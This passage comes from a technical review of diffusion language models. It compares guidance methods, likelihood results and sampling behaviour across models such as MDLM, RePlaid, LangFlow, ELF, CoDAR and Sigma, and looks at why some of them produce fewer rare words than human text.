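- the: 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01

Dividing by the total of 0.50 gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. FUDGE does the same for the next word of an autoregressive model, but this method does it for every position.

This takes one classifier run for each word at each position. For 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 50 million runs per step. Schiff and colleagues offer a shortcut that brings back the gradient, but only to estimate the classifier's output for every possible replacement. They compute the gradient once, with respect to the one-hot vectors of the current tokens. The estimate is probably rougher than in a continuous model, because it has to cover the whole change from one token to another.

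One experiment used a classifier to steer the generation of 1,024 small molecules toward as many rings as possible. Molecules in the training data averaged 1.74 rings. None of the experiments tested guidance on text.

| Model and method | Valid molecules | Valid and new | Average rings in new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, FUDGE | 281 | 104 | 4.89 |
| Masked, classifier weighting | 113 | 86 | 4.75 |
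| Masked, gradient on hidden vectors | 248 | 194 | 3.51 |
| Uniform-state, classifier weighting | 897 | 432 | 4.84 |

The third row shows NOS, an older method that changes the vectors inside the network instead of the tokens. It produced more valid molecules than classifier weighting but followed the request less closely. Schiff and colleagues expected the uniform-state model to be easier to steer because it can revise a token that no longer fits, and the molecule results support this. But the molecules used a vocabulary of only 40 tokens. On web and news text, where the vocabulary was about 30,000 tokens, their uniform-state model predicted text worse than MDLM did, so its steering advantage may not carry over.

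### Classifier-free guidance still works

Classifier-free guidance, which CDCD used on its vectors, carries over to tokens easily because it only needs two sets of probabilities. Schiff and colleagues combine them with this formula and then rescale the results to sum to one:

(probability with the condition)^γ × (probability without it)^(1 − γ)

Suppose the toy probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 are those with a prompt, and that without it they would be 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35. With γ = 2, each word's weight is the square of its probability with the prompt, divided by its probability without it. The weights are 1.00, 0.40 and 0.03, which normalize to final probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. "Cat" rises from 0.50 to 0.70 because the prompt had made it more likely.

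Schiff and colleagues generated DNA for a chosen species and scored, from 0 to 1, how well a separate classifier recognised that species. Raising the guidance strength γ from 1 to 3 improved the uniform-state model's score from 0.91 to 0.94. The masked model's score rose from 0.88 to 0.91 at γ = 2 but fell to 0.78 at γ = 3, and the autoregressive model's fell from 0.87 to 0.74. Strong guidance also made DNA from all three models easier to distinguish from real DNA. On images, the masked model benefited more from guidance than the uniform-state model, so neither type is always easier to guide.

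*Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) describes a second version, which mixes the rates at which tokens change instead of their probabilities. Both versions need a model that can take the condition as an input. Unlike Diffusion-LM, they cannot use a separate parser or tagger.

### Resampling by reward

Another method needs no gradient and accepts any program that can score a text. The sampler generates several drafts in parallel and scores them at intervals. Each time, it redraws the set at random in proportion to weights based on the scores, which tends to copy promising drafts and drop weak ones. If four drafts have weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, four new draws will contain 2.4 copies of the first on average.

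*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) tested selection during generation with a toxicity classifier, to find out what harmful text a model can produce. With eight drafts, the share of toxic texts rose from 0.3% to 64.7%, more than with gradient guidance. Most of the increase came from selecting during generation, because choosing the best of eight finished texts would give at most 2.4%, the share of groups of eight that would contain a toxic text.

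A draft that is still full of blanks is hard to score. The sampler fills all the blanks at once, scores the result and discards the words it filled in. But words drawn at the same time can clash, so the scored text may be one the model would never produce as its final output. *How Reliable are Intermediate Rewards for SMC-based Guidance in Masked Discrete Diffusion* (2026) measured this on artificial problems in which many sequences are invalid, and found that it can seriously harm the guidance. It adds that toxicity guidance may be less affected, because a single swear word can reveal a toxic draft even if the grammar is broken. Guidance toward a parse tree would be affected much more, since a parser needs the whole sentence to make sense.

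Later papers have mostly stayed with such broad properties. *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion through Iterative Refinement* (2025) steers towards positive sentiment, higher or lower toxicity, and low perplexity. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) covers toxicity and fluency.

### What became of Diffusion-LM's tasks?

*A Cheaper and Better Diffusion Language Model with Soft-Masked Noise* (2023) repeated five of Diffusion-LM's six control tasks, using a classifier for four of them. It left out infilling, which masked models can do without any extra method. Its Masked-Diffuse LM applies "soft-masked" noise to embeddings, so despite its name it is not a masked model like MDLM or LLaDA. The studies of discrete guidance described above used other tests, so their scores can't be compared with Diffusion-LM's 86.0 for parse trees.

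| Diffusion-LM task | How a masked model could do it | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Length | place an end-of-text token and ban it earlier | LLaDA already writes within a preset length |
| Sequence of parts of speech | a finite automaton over classes of words | *Twist, Don't Tilt* enforced patterns of arbitrary word classes |
| Mention a given fact | fixed words, or resampling by reward | resampling for toxicity and sentiment |
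| Parse tree, or one phrase at a set position | resampling with a parser as the judge | none in these studies |

For the second row, an automaton can require a word that can be a noun, such as "run", but it can't require the sentence to use that word as a noun rather than a verb. Li and colleagues used a tagger, which takes the context into account.

The move to masks clearly improved control over requirements that a program can check token by token, because these can now be guaranteed, whereas before the model could only be steered toward them. But the move gave up a method for controlling sentence structure that had worked well, though only in a tiny model. Users can now ask a chat model such as LLaDA for a certain kind of sentence, which was impossible with Diffusion-LM, but LLaDA's invalid C++ shows that the output may not meet the request.

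## Have continuous models caught up?

The return to continuous states began in late 2025 with hybrids that kept the masks. In a plain masked model, a masked position gives no hint of the word it hides. CADD attaches a noisy vector to every mask, so the first blank in "the □ □" might also hold (0.72, 0.27), a point between "cat" and "dog". CCDD runs two diffusion processes on the same passage. One masks its tokens, the other adds Gaussian noise to vectors representing it, and a single network is trained to undo both.

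Purely continuous models followed in 2026. At small scale, the best of them now predict text about as well as masked models, though both remain well behind autoregressive models on that measure. The quality of the text they generate is more disputed, because the usual score is easy to raise without improving the text.

### RePlaid put both families under one protocol

Plaid's 64-fold compute gap and the masked models' 14- to 16-fold gap came from different experiments, so nobody knew how much of the difference was due to the method. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues published the first comparison under a single protocol. They rebuilt Plaid as RePlaid, using the same Transformer as MDLM and Duo but keeping Plaid's 16-number learned embeddings, softmax-weighted average, learned noise schedule and likelihood loss. They followed the protocol of *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*,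 with the same text and five compute budgets. Self-conditioning adds about 8% to the training computation, so they shortened RePlaid's runs to compensate.

The last column below comes from a separate experiment, in which models with about 0.1 billion parameters were trained for a million steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

| Model | Compute gap | Perplexity bound on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
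| Autoregressive | 1 | 17.5 (exact) |
| MDLM (masked) | 14 | 23.1 |
| RePlaid (continuous) | 20 | 22.1 |
| Duo (uniform-state) | 22 | 25.2 |
| RePlaid without self-conditioning | 27 | 23.6 |

RePlaid trails MDLM in one experiment and leads in the other, probably because of how long the models were trained. The compute gap is measured with each method at its best model size for a given budget, and RePlaid's best size is 1.8 times smaller than MDLM's. In practice, developers often train a small model far beyond its compute-optimal point because a small model is cheaper to run. RePlaid benefits more from this extra training. For models of equal size, the losses are equal when MDLM has had about 6.9 times its optimal compute and RePlaid about 3.1 times its own, and RePlaid is ahead after that. The OpenWebText runs fit this pattern. The bounds were almost equal after 250,000 steps, at 24.9 for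 RePlaid and 25.0 for MDLM, and RePlaid's one-point lead appeared later.

RePlaid's lead over masked models is less secure than it appears in the table. MD4, the other masked model of 2024, also reached 22.1 on OpenWebText, and a variant of it reached 21.8. Yang and colleagues list both results but leave them out of the ranking because those runs lowered the learning rate during training, which improves the final score. On One Billion Word, MDLM stayed ahead with 30.8 to RePlaid's 31.6. All these figures are only bounds, so it is fair to call RePlaid and the masked models about level.

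### What remains of the 64-fold gap

Yang and colleagues also trained the 2023 design of Plaid on OpenWebText, at the same size and for the same number of steps as RePlaid. Its bound was 24.4, against 22.1 for RePlaid, a difference of about 3% in loss. In Gulrajani and Hashimoto's tests, halving the compute raised Plaid's loss by about the same amount. This suggests that the redesign lowers loss roughly as much as doubling the compute would, which explains only part of the more than threefold fall from 64 to 20. The rest probably comes from differences between the two experiments.

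The old figure therefore measured one experiment correctly, but it was a poor basis for comparing continuous and masked diffusion. Plaid, from 2023, even beat Duo in this test, 24.4 to 25.2, although Duo came out two years later. A 20-fold gap to autoregressive models remains. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet tested whether the trend holds for models with billions of parameters.

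They removed RePlaid's components one at a time to see which of them mattered:

| Version | Bound on OpenWebText |
|---|---|
| Full RePlaid | 22.1 |
| Without the closeness part of the logits | 22.5 |
| Without self-conditioning | 23.6 |
| Without the learned noise schedule | 24.4 |
| With random, frozen embeddings | 39.4 |

The order is the same as in the 2023 tests of Plaid. Without learned embeddings, RePlaid would have been the worst of the diffusion models compared on OpenWebText. Several rival continuous models from 2026 use fixed one-hot vectors instead, so this result matters for judging them.

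The learned embeddings are compact. About seven directions account for 90% of the variation among them, and words with the same part of speech tend to lie close together. When Yang and colleagues added a cross-entropy penalty at every noise level, the embeddings spread out, as CDCD's embeddings tended to do, and the bound rose from 22.1 to 26.1. They don't claim that the compact arrangement causes the better likelihood. MDLM got worse when they gave it RePlaid's embedding design.

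The learned noise schedule spreads the difficulty almost evenly over the steps, which CDCD needed time warping to do. Yang and colleagues prove that, with a perfect denoiser, the best such schedule removes information about the text at a constant rate.

### LangFlow placed its steps where words become recognisable

*LangFlow* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) had claimed in April that a continuous model could rival discrete ones. LangFlow works much like CDCD, and its main sampler likewise adds no fresh noise during generation.

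The main improvement is in the noise schedule. On the time scale common in image diffusion, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean data, LangFlow could already identify nearly every word by time 0.2. Evenly spaced steps would mostly fall after that point, when almost nothing is left to decide. Chen and colleagues measured how fast the loss changes with the noise level and found that this rate closely follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. They fitted that curve during training and used it to space the steps, much as CDCD did with time warping. This lowered generative perplexity from about 1,000 to 154, before other improvements.

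With 1,024 steps on OpenWebText, the final LangFlow model had a generative perplexity of 36.5, compared with 77.7 for Duo, 104.9 for MDLM and 35.9 for an autoregressive model. It also did better than Duo and MDLM on Sudoku, where every answer is either right or wrong. It solved 61% of the hard puzzles, or 76% with a fixed noise schedule, while Duo solved 52% and MDLM 50%.

### LangFlow's perplexity was too low

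LangFlow also reported a perplexity bound of 24.6 on OpenWebText, close to MDLM's, but Yang and colleagues found that it was not a valid bound.

When generation is deterministic, one can estimate the probability of a text by running the process backwards, from the text to noise. If vectors near the text spread out as they move towards noise, a larger region of starting noise leads to that text, so the model generates it more often. The estimator measures this spreading by nudging the vectors and recording how their movement changes.

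Self-conditioning complicates this because nudging the vectors also changes the earlier prediction that the denoiser receives as an extra input. LangFlow's estimator held that prediction fixed. Suppose that, along one dimension, the nudge's direct effect adds 0.5 to the log probability and its effect through the earlier prediction subtracts 0.3. The correct contribution is 0.2, but the estimator would give 0.5, and such errors add up over the many dimensions of each token.

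Yang and colleagues evaluated both models with and without the correction on 1,024 passages. The last row gives Plaid's likelihood bound on the full test set. This bound does not depend on this estimator.

| Method | RePlaid | LangFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prediction held fixed | 15.5 | 24.9 |
| Corrected | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plaid's likelihood bound | 22.1 | 32.2 |

The fault is obvious from the 15.5, which would mean that a small diffusion model beats the autoregressive model, which scores 17.5. The corrected figure is a loose bound. Averaging over 32 noise samples per passage tightened LangFlow's bound to about 29, still clearly worse than MDLM's 23.1.

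Chen and colleagues have since added the corrected values to their paper, next to the original 24.6. But they still use the uncorrected estimator in their test on seven other text collections, so LangFlow's wins over MDLM on three of them can't be relied on. The Sudoku results do not depend on this estimator.

The two teams also disagree about the value of a modern network. When Chen and colleagues retrained Plaid as a baseline, they kept its original Transformer because Plaid did worse with the newer one. One would expect the opposite from RePlaid's results.

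### ELF borrowed its vectors from a text encoder

*ELF* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities only at the last step. Its denoiser predicts a clean vector at each position, as Diffusion-LM's did, and learns mainly from squared error.

The vectors come from T5, an existing language model whose encoder reads the whole passage. In Plaid, "bank" has one embedding wherever it occurs, but in ELF its vector depends on whether the passage mentions a river or a loan. ELF needs the encoder only for training. It works like this:

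1. Mix each clean vector with noise along a straight line: state = t × clean vector + (1 − t) × noise.
2. Train the denoiser to predict the clean vector from the state.
3. To generate, start from noise at t = 0 and repeatedly move the state at the velocity (prediction − state) / (1 − t).
4. At t = 1, switch the same network to a second mode, in which it computes logits, and take the most probable token at each position.

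For example, let t be 0.5, the state (0.4, 0.9) and the prediction (0.82, 0.34). The velocity is (0.84, −1.12), and a step of 0.1 moves the state to

(0.4, 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.84, −1.12) = (0.48, 0.79)

About a fifth of the training examples practise the last step, using deliberately damaged vectors so that it isn't trivial.

Hu and colleagues also tried training the embeddings jointly with the denoiser, which gave the worst results of the options they tested. RePlaid's results, however, seem to favor joint training. The results probably differ because ELF is trained mainly on squared error, without Plaid's likelihood bound.

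ELF also applies classifier-free guidance to self-conditioning, using the denoiser's own earlier output as the condition instead of a prompt. Hu and colleagues trained the network to produce the guided prediction directly, so guidance takes no extra computation during generation.

ELF, with 105 million parameters, reached a generative perplexity of 24 on OpenWebText in 32 steps. It was trained on 45 billion tokens, whereas earlier diffusion models typically used over 500 billion. That count excludes the text used to pretrain its T5 encoder, but an encoder trained from scratch on OpenWebText did only slightly worse.

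ELF's results on tasks with reference answers are more informative. Hu and colleagues trained separate versions for translation and summarising news and compared them with models of similar size. ROUGE-1, like BLEU, measures overlap with a reference text.

| Model | German to English (BLEU) | News summaries (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| ELF | 26.4 | 36.0 |
| Autoregressive | 25.2 | 30.5 |
| MDLM | 18.4 | 33.4 |
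| Duo | 21.3 | 31.4 |

CDCD had scored 24.9 on the same translation test, so continuous models were already competitive at translation before ELF. Hu and colleagues did not measure ELF's perplexity on real text, noting that likelihoods for such models can require additional training. ELF therefore can't be ranked against RePlaid or MDLM on perplexity.

### Lower generative perplexity can mean duller text

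Very predictable text, such as ReMDM's "love love love", can have an excellent generative perplexity. When Chen and colleagues let LangFlow's sampler add fresh noise and lowered the temperature to 0.9, LangFlow's generative perplexity fell from 36.5 to 23.8. This is far better than the autoregressive model's 35.9, but the autoregressive model predicts real text much more accurately, so it is hard to believe that LangFlow writes better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LangFlow's words are less varied than those of some discrete models, though they saw no noticeable loss of quality.

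ELF's generative perplexity of 24 also depends on its settings. Stronger guidance lowers both perplexity and variety, so 24 is only one point on a curve. Hu and colleagues show the whole curve, and larger versions of ELF, with up to 652 million parameters, produced better text at equal variety.

RePlaid has the same weakness. With self-conditioning and 1,024 steps, its generative perplexity was about 21, but its words were less varied than those of any other model in the comparison. Yang and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning, which makes the model more certain with every step. RePlaid's score on MAUVE, which also takes variety into account, dropped at 512 and 1,024 steps.

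MAUVE also changes the ranking of the other models. ELF did much worse than most of them, although it had one of the best generative perplexities. RePlaid without self-conditioning beat Duo at every step count. Yang and colleagues had an interest in this outcome, but they used the published versions of the rival models and reported where their own model got worse.

Models can also be compared on arithmetic, where style doesn't affect the score. In a common test, small models learn to write Python solutions from a set of artificial problems called TinyGSM, then write programs to answer the GSM8K questions. ELF solved 40.8%, compared with 36.0% for Duo. RePlaid solved 42.5% without self-conditioning, compared with 40.3% for the best discrete model in that comparison, but this 2.2-point difference is small enough to be chance.

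Davis, Roos and colleagues (2026) got a very different result on the same test in *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models*. Their version of Plaid solved 12.0% of problems without self-conditioning and 28.4% with it, both below the 33.7% of their uniform-state model. They trained for fewer steps and used different sampling settings. Yang and colleagues had found one setting especially effective, a "score temperature" that only continuous models have. The 30-point difference between two close relatives of Plaid is much larger than any lead either family has shown over the other, so small wins on this benchmark are weak evidence that either family is better.

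### Reaching a whole text in a few steps

The main practical argument for continuous diffusion is speed. A masked model that fills many blanks at once draws the words independently, so it can mix "New York" and "Los Angeles" into "New Angeles". A continuous model can avoid this if it learns to take the right kind of long denoising step.

*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) explains that, under mild conditions, every diffusion process has a deterministic counterpart, called a flow, with the same distribution at each noise level. In a flow, each starting point follows one fixed path to one text.

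In a toy example, a model can write only two passages, and its state is a single number, with +1 for "New York" and −1 for "Los Angeles". Generation starts at 0.3. This state is pure noise, so the denoiser can only predict the average of the two passages, which is 0. One big step towards that prediction would end at 0, a useless blend of both cities. With small steps, the positive state soon makes "New York" a little more likely, so the prediction rises above 0 and the path bends towards +1. Positive starting points lead to "New York" and negative ones to "Los Angeles", so the model produces each city half the time and never a blend.

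A flow map is a network that learns to jump along these paths. Given a state, its time and a target time, it predicts the state at the target time. In the example, it would send 0.3 straight to +1. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) defines the jump as the integral of the velocity, which is the sum of all the small steps in between.

Training a flow map is a form of distillation, in which a fast model learns to reproduce the results of a slow one. Researchers can check a long jump by comparing it with two shorter jumps over the same stretch, since both should end at the same point. *Discrete Flow Maps* (2026) explains that researchers can train the slow model first and then distil it, or do both at once.

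The model still chooses the final token at each position separately, but the vectors at all positions come from the same jump, so they should already correspond to the same city. In practice, this jump is hard to learn because a perfect flow map would send 0.01 to "New York" and −0.01 to "Los Angeles", and networks are poor at such abrupt changes. Davis and colleagues describe a related problem in ordinary text denoisers, where a tiny change in an undecided state near the end of generation can flip the predicted word.

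Hu and colleagues report that ELF without distillation had better generative perplexity in few steps than distilled versions of MDLM and Duo and the distilled model from *Flow Map Language Models* (2026). A distilled ELF was ahead at every setting from 1 to 32 steps. These results show that continuous models can be fast, but they again rely on generative perplexity.

Discrete models can also generate text quickly. *Discrete Flow Maps* compares against several distilled discrete models, including some trained with Di4C, a method that helps the fast model capture how words at different positions depend on each other. Continuous models don't always produce good text in few steps. RePlaid with self-conditioning did poorly below about 64 steps. The deterministic paths that flow maps rely on can also reduce quality somewhat, since LangFlow and ELF both had lower generative perplexity when their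 samplers added noise, as did RePlaid when it took many steps.

### Larger models

Until October 2026, nearly all the evidence came from models with about 0.1 billion parameters. Two studies published that month used much larger models and got different results.

Davis and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens. One is a purely continuous flow on one-hot vectors. The other, SemiCat, is a hybrid that came out of their work on self-conditioning, whose benefits Dieleman had called hard to explain. They identify two causes:

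- **Unfamiliar states:** late in the process, training shows the model vectors close to clean words. During generation, the vectors move towards averages of several candidates instead, which the model has rarely seen. Adding random blends of words to the training examples raised accuracy on the arithmetic test from 4.4% to 16.0%.
- **Hidden words:** noise on one-hot vectors hides most words when the vocabulary is large, as Pynadath and colleagues had argued. The model may be unable to tell which variable name it has just written. Self-conditioning gives it a cleaner version of its own draft.

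To fix the second problem, SemiCat fully reveals some words at random times, as CANDI does. This raised accuracy to 32.9%, about level with the discrete models. Longer training and a better sampler brought it to 49.9%, but Davis and colleagues did not give the discrete models the same improvements.

The table shows the large models' accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The scores of the autoregressive model, MDLM and Duo come from *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which used the same amount of training text.

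| Test | Autoregressive | MDLM | Duo | One-hot flow | SemiCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 72.7 | 50.5 | 53.4 | 42.6 | 61.8 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 71.9 | 62.8 | 59.6 | 37.9 | 64.8 |
| Elementary science facts (OBQA) | 40.4 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 26.8 | 30.2 |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 78.1 | 62.2 | 62.7 | 56.4 | 70.3 |
| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 36.2 | 34.7 | 35.0 | 28.2 | 35.3 |
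| Social situations (SIQA) | 41.9 | 39.2 | 39.0 | 36.4 | 40.4 |

SemiCat clearly beats both discrete models on four tests, ties on reading comprehension and loses on science facts. The one-hot flow comes last on every test. It does worse than guessing on yes/no questions, which suggests the scoring method is partly at fault. Davis and colleagues scored their own models by cross-entropy because it worked better for them than a likelihood bound, and this choice may also have helped SemiCat against the discrete models. The one-hot flow also lacks learned embeddings, the most valuable part of RePlaid, so its failure is weak evidence about models of Plaid's type.

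SemiCat's success only partly supports continuous diffusion, because the model finalizes words during generation, as a masked model does. Davis and colleagues note that randomly revealing words also interrupts the smooth paths and makes the model harder to speed up with continuous methods.

The other study, *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), tested Plaid's design at full scale. It presented Nemotron-Labs-Sigma, a family of NVIDIA models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and publicly available weights. Sigma's creators, several of whom had worked on RePlaid, call it the first large-scale continuous diffusion language model, although TESS 2 had reached 7 billion parameters in 2025. Sigma keeps Plaid's 16-number embeddings and softmax, and generates text in blocks of 32 tokens.

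According to the paper, Sigma outperforms masked and autoregressive baselines on standard mathematics and programming tests, with the largest consistent gains in programming. Sigma shares its basic network with the masked and autoregressive models it builds on, and the team matched their size and computation, so this result is the strongest evidence so far that continuous diffusion works beyond small models.

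But Sigma learned only partly through diffusion. The team started from an autoregressive model already trained on a trillion tokens, then trained it on another 300 billion with a combination of diffusion and autoregressive losses. Starting from an autoregressive model made training faster and lowered the final loss. In an earlier test without this step, a 3-billion-parameter version had a perplexity competitive with that of a masked model of the same size.

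Sigma also tests the argument about speed. Distillation let it generate about 8 tokens per run of the network in mathematics and 4 in programming, with almost no loss of accuracy. The most effective method only made the distribution of the fast model's outputs match the slow model's, whereas a flow map teaches the fast model to follow the slow one's paths. DiffusionGemma, a discrete model with a larger block size, generates nearly 20 tokens per step, though with a considerable loss of accuracy on hard mathematics. The two models differ too much for a direct comparison, but discrete diffusion has clearly kept up on speed. It has also been scaled further, since the largest open discrete model has more than ten times Sigma's 8 billion parameters.

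## What access to token probabilities do the new continuous models give?

The new continuous models differ in whether they give token probabilities before the text is finished. LangFlow and RePlaid compute them at every step, while ELF computes them only at the last step. *CoDAR* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) uses a separate autoregressive network to choose the tokens after diffusion ends.

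The table applies the three questions from the opening section to each design.

| Design | Denoiser output | State passed on | When and how it picks words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-LM | a vector at each position | noisy vectors | at the end, the most probable token |
| Plaid, RePlaid | a softmax at each position | noisy vectors, plus the last averaged embedding | at the end; RePlaid takes the most probable token |
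| LangFlow | a softmax at each position | noisy vectors, plus the last averaged embedding | at the end, the most probable token |
| ELF | a vector at each position, and a softmax only at the last step | noisy vectors, plus the last predicted vector | at the end, the most probable token |
| CoDAR | a vector at each position | noisy vectors | after the diffusion, a second network draws one token at a time |
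| Masked models (MDLM, LLaDA) | a softmax at each masked position | tokens and masks | draws a token whenever it fills a blank |
| Uniform-state models (Duo, DiffusionGemma) | a softmax at each position | tokens, some of them wrong | draws tokens throughout and can replace them later |

None of the continuous models draws a word while the text is still taking shape.

### CoDAR chooses its words with an autoregressive decoder

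CoDAR's diffusion model learns to generate the vectors of an existing text-embedding model, with 64 numbers per token. The second network, a decoder with the architecture of the small GPT-2, receives all the finished vectors at once and writes the text from left to right.

Shen and colleagues chose this design because converting each vector to a token separately worked badly. They trained two networks to recover the original tokens from such vectors. A linear classifier, which processes one vector at a time, recovered 15% of the tokens, and an autoregressive decoder recovered 84%. With 768 numbers per token, the figures were 30% and 92%. Unlike the classifier, the decoder uses the whole passage and the words it has already written. If the vectors leave open whether the city is New York or Los Angeles, a decoder that has written "New" can continue with "York".

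Sampling words also makes it possible to use an ordinary temperature setting again. The table shows the effect of temperature on OpenWebText with 250 diffusion steps. The diversity score is higher when fewer short word sequences repeat.

| Text | Generative perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 16.8 | 0.22 |
| CoDAR, temperature 0 | 47.7 | 0.17 |
| CoDAR, temperature 0.5 | 66.3 | 0.27 |
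| CoDAR, temperature 1 | 164.9 | 0.48 |
| MDLM | 123.7 | 0.48 |
| CoDAR's decoder, given pure noise | 14.2 | 0.04 |

At equal diversity, MDLM has better generative perplexity. CoDAR's perplexity is better at low temperatures, where its diversity is also closer to that of real text, but the comparison varies the temperature only for CoDAR. The last row shows that the decoder can produce very predictable, repetitive text without the diffusion model, so some of CoDAR's fluency may come from the decoder alone.

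The decoder's probabilities allow the same token bans and temperature changes as those of any autoregressive model, but they are available only after the diffusion model has determined most of the content. Shen and colleagues trained the decoder on clean vectors with a little added noise, so it probably can't accurately decode the much noisier vectors from early steps. The decoder also generates one token at a time, which loses some of the speed of parallel generation.

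### ELF and rare words

Picking words only at the end may also affect which words a model uses. In October, *GRAFT* (Yang and Pan, 2026) compared 1,000 texts from each size of ELF with 1,000 human documents from OpenWebText, the collection ELF was trained on. It grouped the words by how common they are in English generally. The table gives each group's percentage of the text.

| Frequency in English | ELF, 105M | ELF, 652M | Human text | ELF 652M relative to human |
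|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 per million words | 20.81 | 22.64 | 21.27 | 1.06 |
| 1 to 10 per million | 3.14 | 5.82 | 8.12 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 to 1 per million | 0.44 | 0.80 | 2.51 | 0.32 |
| Below 0.1 per million | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Not in the word list | 1.67 | 1.35 | 0.66 | 2.05 |

The larger model used more of the moderately rare words but still used the rarest ones at about 0.3 times the human rate. The two models also ran with different sampler settings. ELF often wrote invented words instead, especially names. One news summary said that a Barcelona president called "Neyll" had resigned. In ELF's summaries, 3.5% of names appeared neither in the source article nor in the word list, compared with 0.8% in summaries written by people.

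Yang and Pan tried to fix this by varying ELF's number of steps, guidance strength and final temperature, and by testing the larger models. The share of rare words, those that occur fewer than 10 times per million words, stayed between 0.33 and 0.65 times the human rate. Sampling the final tokens at temperature 2, instead of taking the most probable ones, raised it only from 4.70% to 4.83% of the text. Sampling has little effect because, by the last step, ELF gives a single token more than 0.99 probability at 95 to 98% of positions.

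GPT-2 behaves very differently. The same trained model can produce almost any share of rare words, depending on how it picks from its probabilities:

| GPT-2's rule for picking a token | Rare words (%) |
|---|---|
| Always the most probable | 0.0 |
| Draw from the 50 most probable | 5.6 |
| Draw from the top tokens that together have 95% probability | 10.1 |
| Draw from the full distribution | 14.6 |
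| Human text, for comparison | 11.5 |

A masked model can also fall short on rare words if its sampler favours confident predictions. At temperature 1, LLaDA reached 11.2% when it filled the blanks in random order, but only 7.2% when it started with those it could predict most confidently, as it normally does. It sampled the words from its predicted probabilities in both cases.

### Where the rare words disappear

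Yang and Pan blame averaging. Suppose that "dog" is a rare word in the toy vocabulary, and that the denoiser gives "cat" a probability of 0.70 and "dog" 0.30. A model that draws from these probabilities writes "dog" 30% of the time. The averaged embedding is

0.70 × (1.0, 0.0) + 0.30 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.94, 0.18)

which is much closer to "cat". If the model moves towards this point, the next prediction may favour "cat" even more.

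They tested this explanation on the smallest ELF with human documents, where the right words are known:

1. **The last step is not at fault.** They encoded 128 documents as clean vectors and ran only ELF's final decoding step. It recovered all but one of 124,212 tokens.
2. **Denoising loses rare words.** They gave ELF's denoising and decoding modes the same noisy vectors, halfway between noise and clean text. On the commonest words, the denoising mode made 1.0% errors and the decoding mode 0.7%. On words that occur 1 to 10 times per million, the error rates were 21.9% and 7.3%.
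3. **A strong competitor predicts the loss.** They measured the probability of the strongest competing word at 4,036 positions with a rare word. ELF lost 7% of the rare words in the tenth of positions with the weakest competitors and 92% in the tenth with the strongest. In 32% of the losses, that competitor took the rare word's place.

The first result also helps interpret CoDAR's 15%. ELF picks each token separately too, but its decoding step first runs the whole network over all positions. The two experiments used different vectors, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, a continuous model evidently does not need an autoregressive decoder to recover words from clean vectors.

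The third result is weaker evidence for averaging than it seems. Any method that picks the most probable word will miss a rare word when another is much more probable. At the noise level of that test, both modes missed most rare words, and the denoising mode was not clearly worse. It made extra errors only at lower noise levels.

Averaging is also not a mistake in itself. In the earlier two-city example, a model that averaged at every step still wrote each city half the time. With a perfect denoiser and small enough steps, a continuous model would also write "dog" 30% of the time. So averaging must combine with another fault, most likely the denoiser's errors on rare words.

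### LangFlow has the probabilities but never draws from them

Unlike ELF, LangFlow has no separate denoising mode. Chen and colleagues trained its softmax with cross-entropy at every noise level, and the sampler uses those probabilities to compute the average embedding. If ELF's only problem were that it predicts bare vectors, LangFlow should not have that problem.

But LangFlow also uses too few rare words, though the shortfall is less severe. Rare words appear 0.77 times as often in its output as in human text, and those that occur less than once per million words appear about half as often. Taking more steps did not help, as 9.4% of its words were rare with 32 steps and 8.7% with 256.

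LangFlow therefore computes a distribution over words but doesn't draw words at random from it. A probability of 0.40 for "dog" shifts its average towards "dog", but doesn't give "dog" a 40% chance of being picked. At the end, the sampler takes the most probable word at each position.

However, drawing words at every step does not necessarily produce more rare words. Yang and Pan also ran LangFlow with another group's sampler, which draws a clean word at each position at every step and moves towards the drawn words instead of the average. Among texts that passed limits on invented words and repetition, 7.8% of words were rare, slightly below the 8.3% with LangFlow's own sampler.

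RePlaid averages in the same way as LangFlow, so it may have the same shortage, but Yang and Pan tested only ELF and LangFlow. RePlaid's low word variety with self-conditioning would be consistent with the shortage, though word variety mostly reflects common words.

### How GRAFT puts rare words back

GRAFT, the repair that Yang and Pan propose, needs no retraining:

1. Start from noise and stop partway, when many positions still have several plausible words.
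2. Compute the token probabilities at every position.
3. Find positions where a rare word has a probability above 0.08 but is not the most probable. Choose up to eight of these words.
4. Restart from the same noise, with the chosen words fixed in place from the beginning.

After four such rounds, the model writes the whole text around up to 32 fixed words. The table shows rare-word rates relative to human text, and its last column shows the percentage of all words that are not in the word list. That figure is 1.1% for human text, counted the same way.

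| Model | Rare words, before → after | Rare words if GRAFT fixes the most probable word instead | Invented words, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF, 105M | 0.42 → 0.82 | 0.45 | 2.6 → 2.6 |
| ELF, 342M | 0.48 → 1.01 | – | 2.0 → 3.1 |
| ELF, 652M | 0.64 → 1.10 | – | 2.7 → 2.9 |
| LangFlow | 0.77 → 1.25 | 0.82 | 3.3 → 3.6 |

LangFlow exceeded the human rate, but a version that fixed fewer words brought it to 1.03. The third column shows that restarting and fixing words made little difference by themselves.

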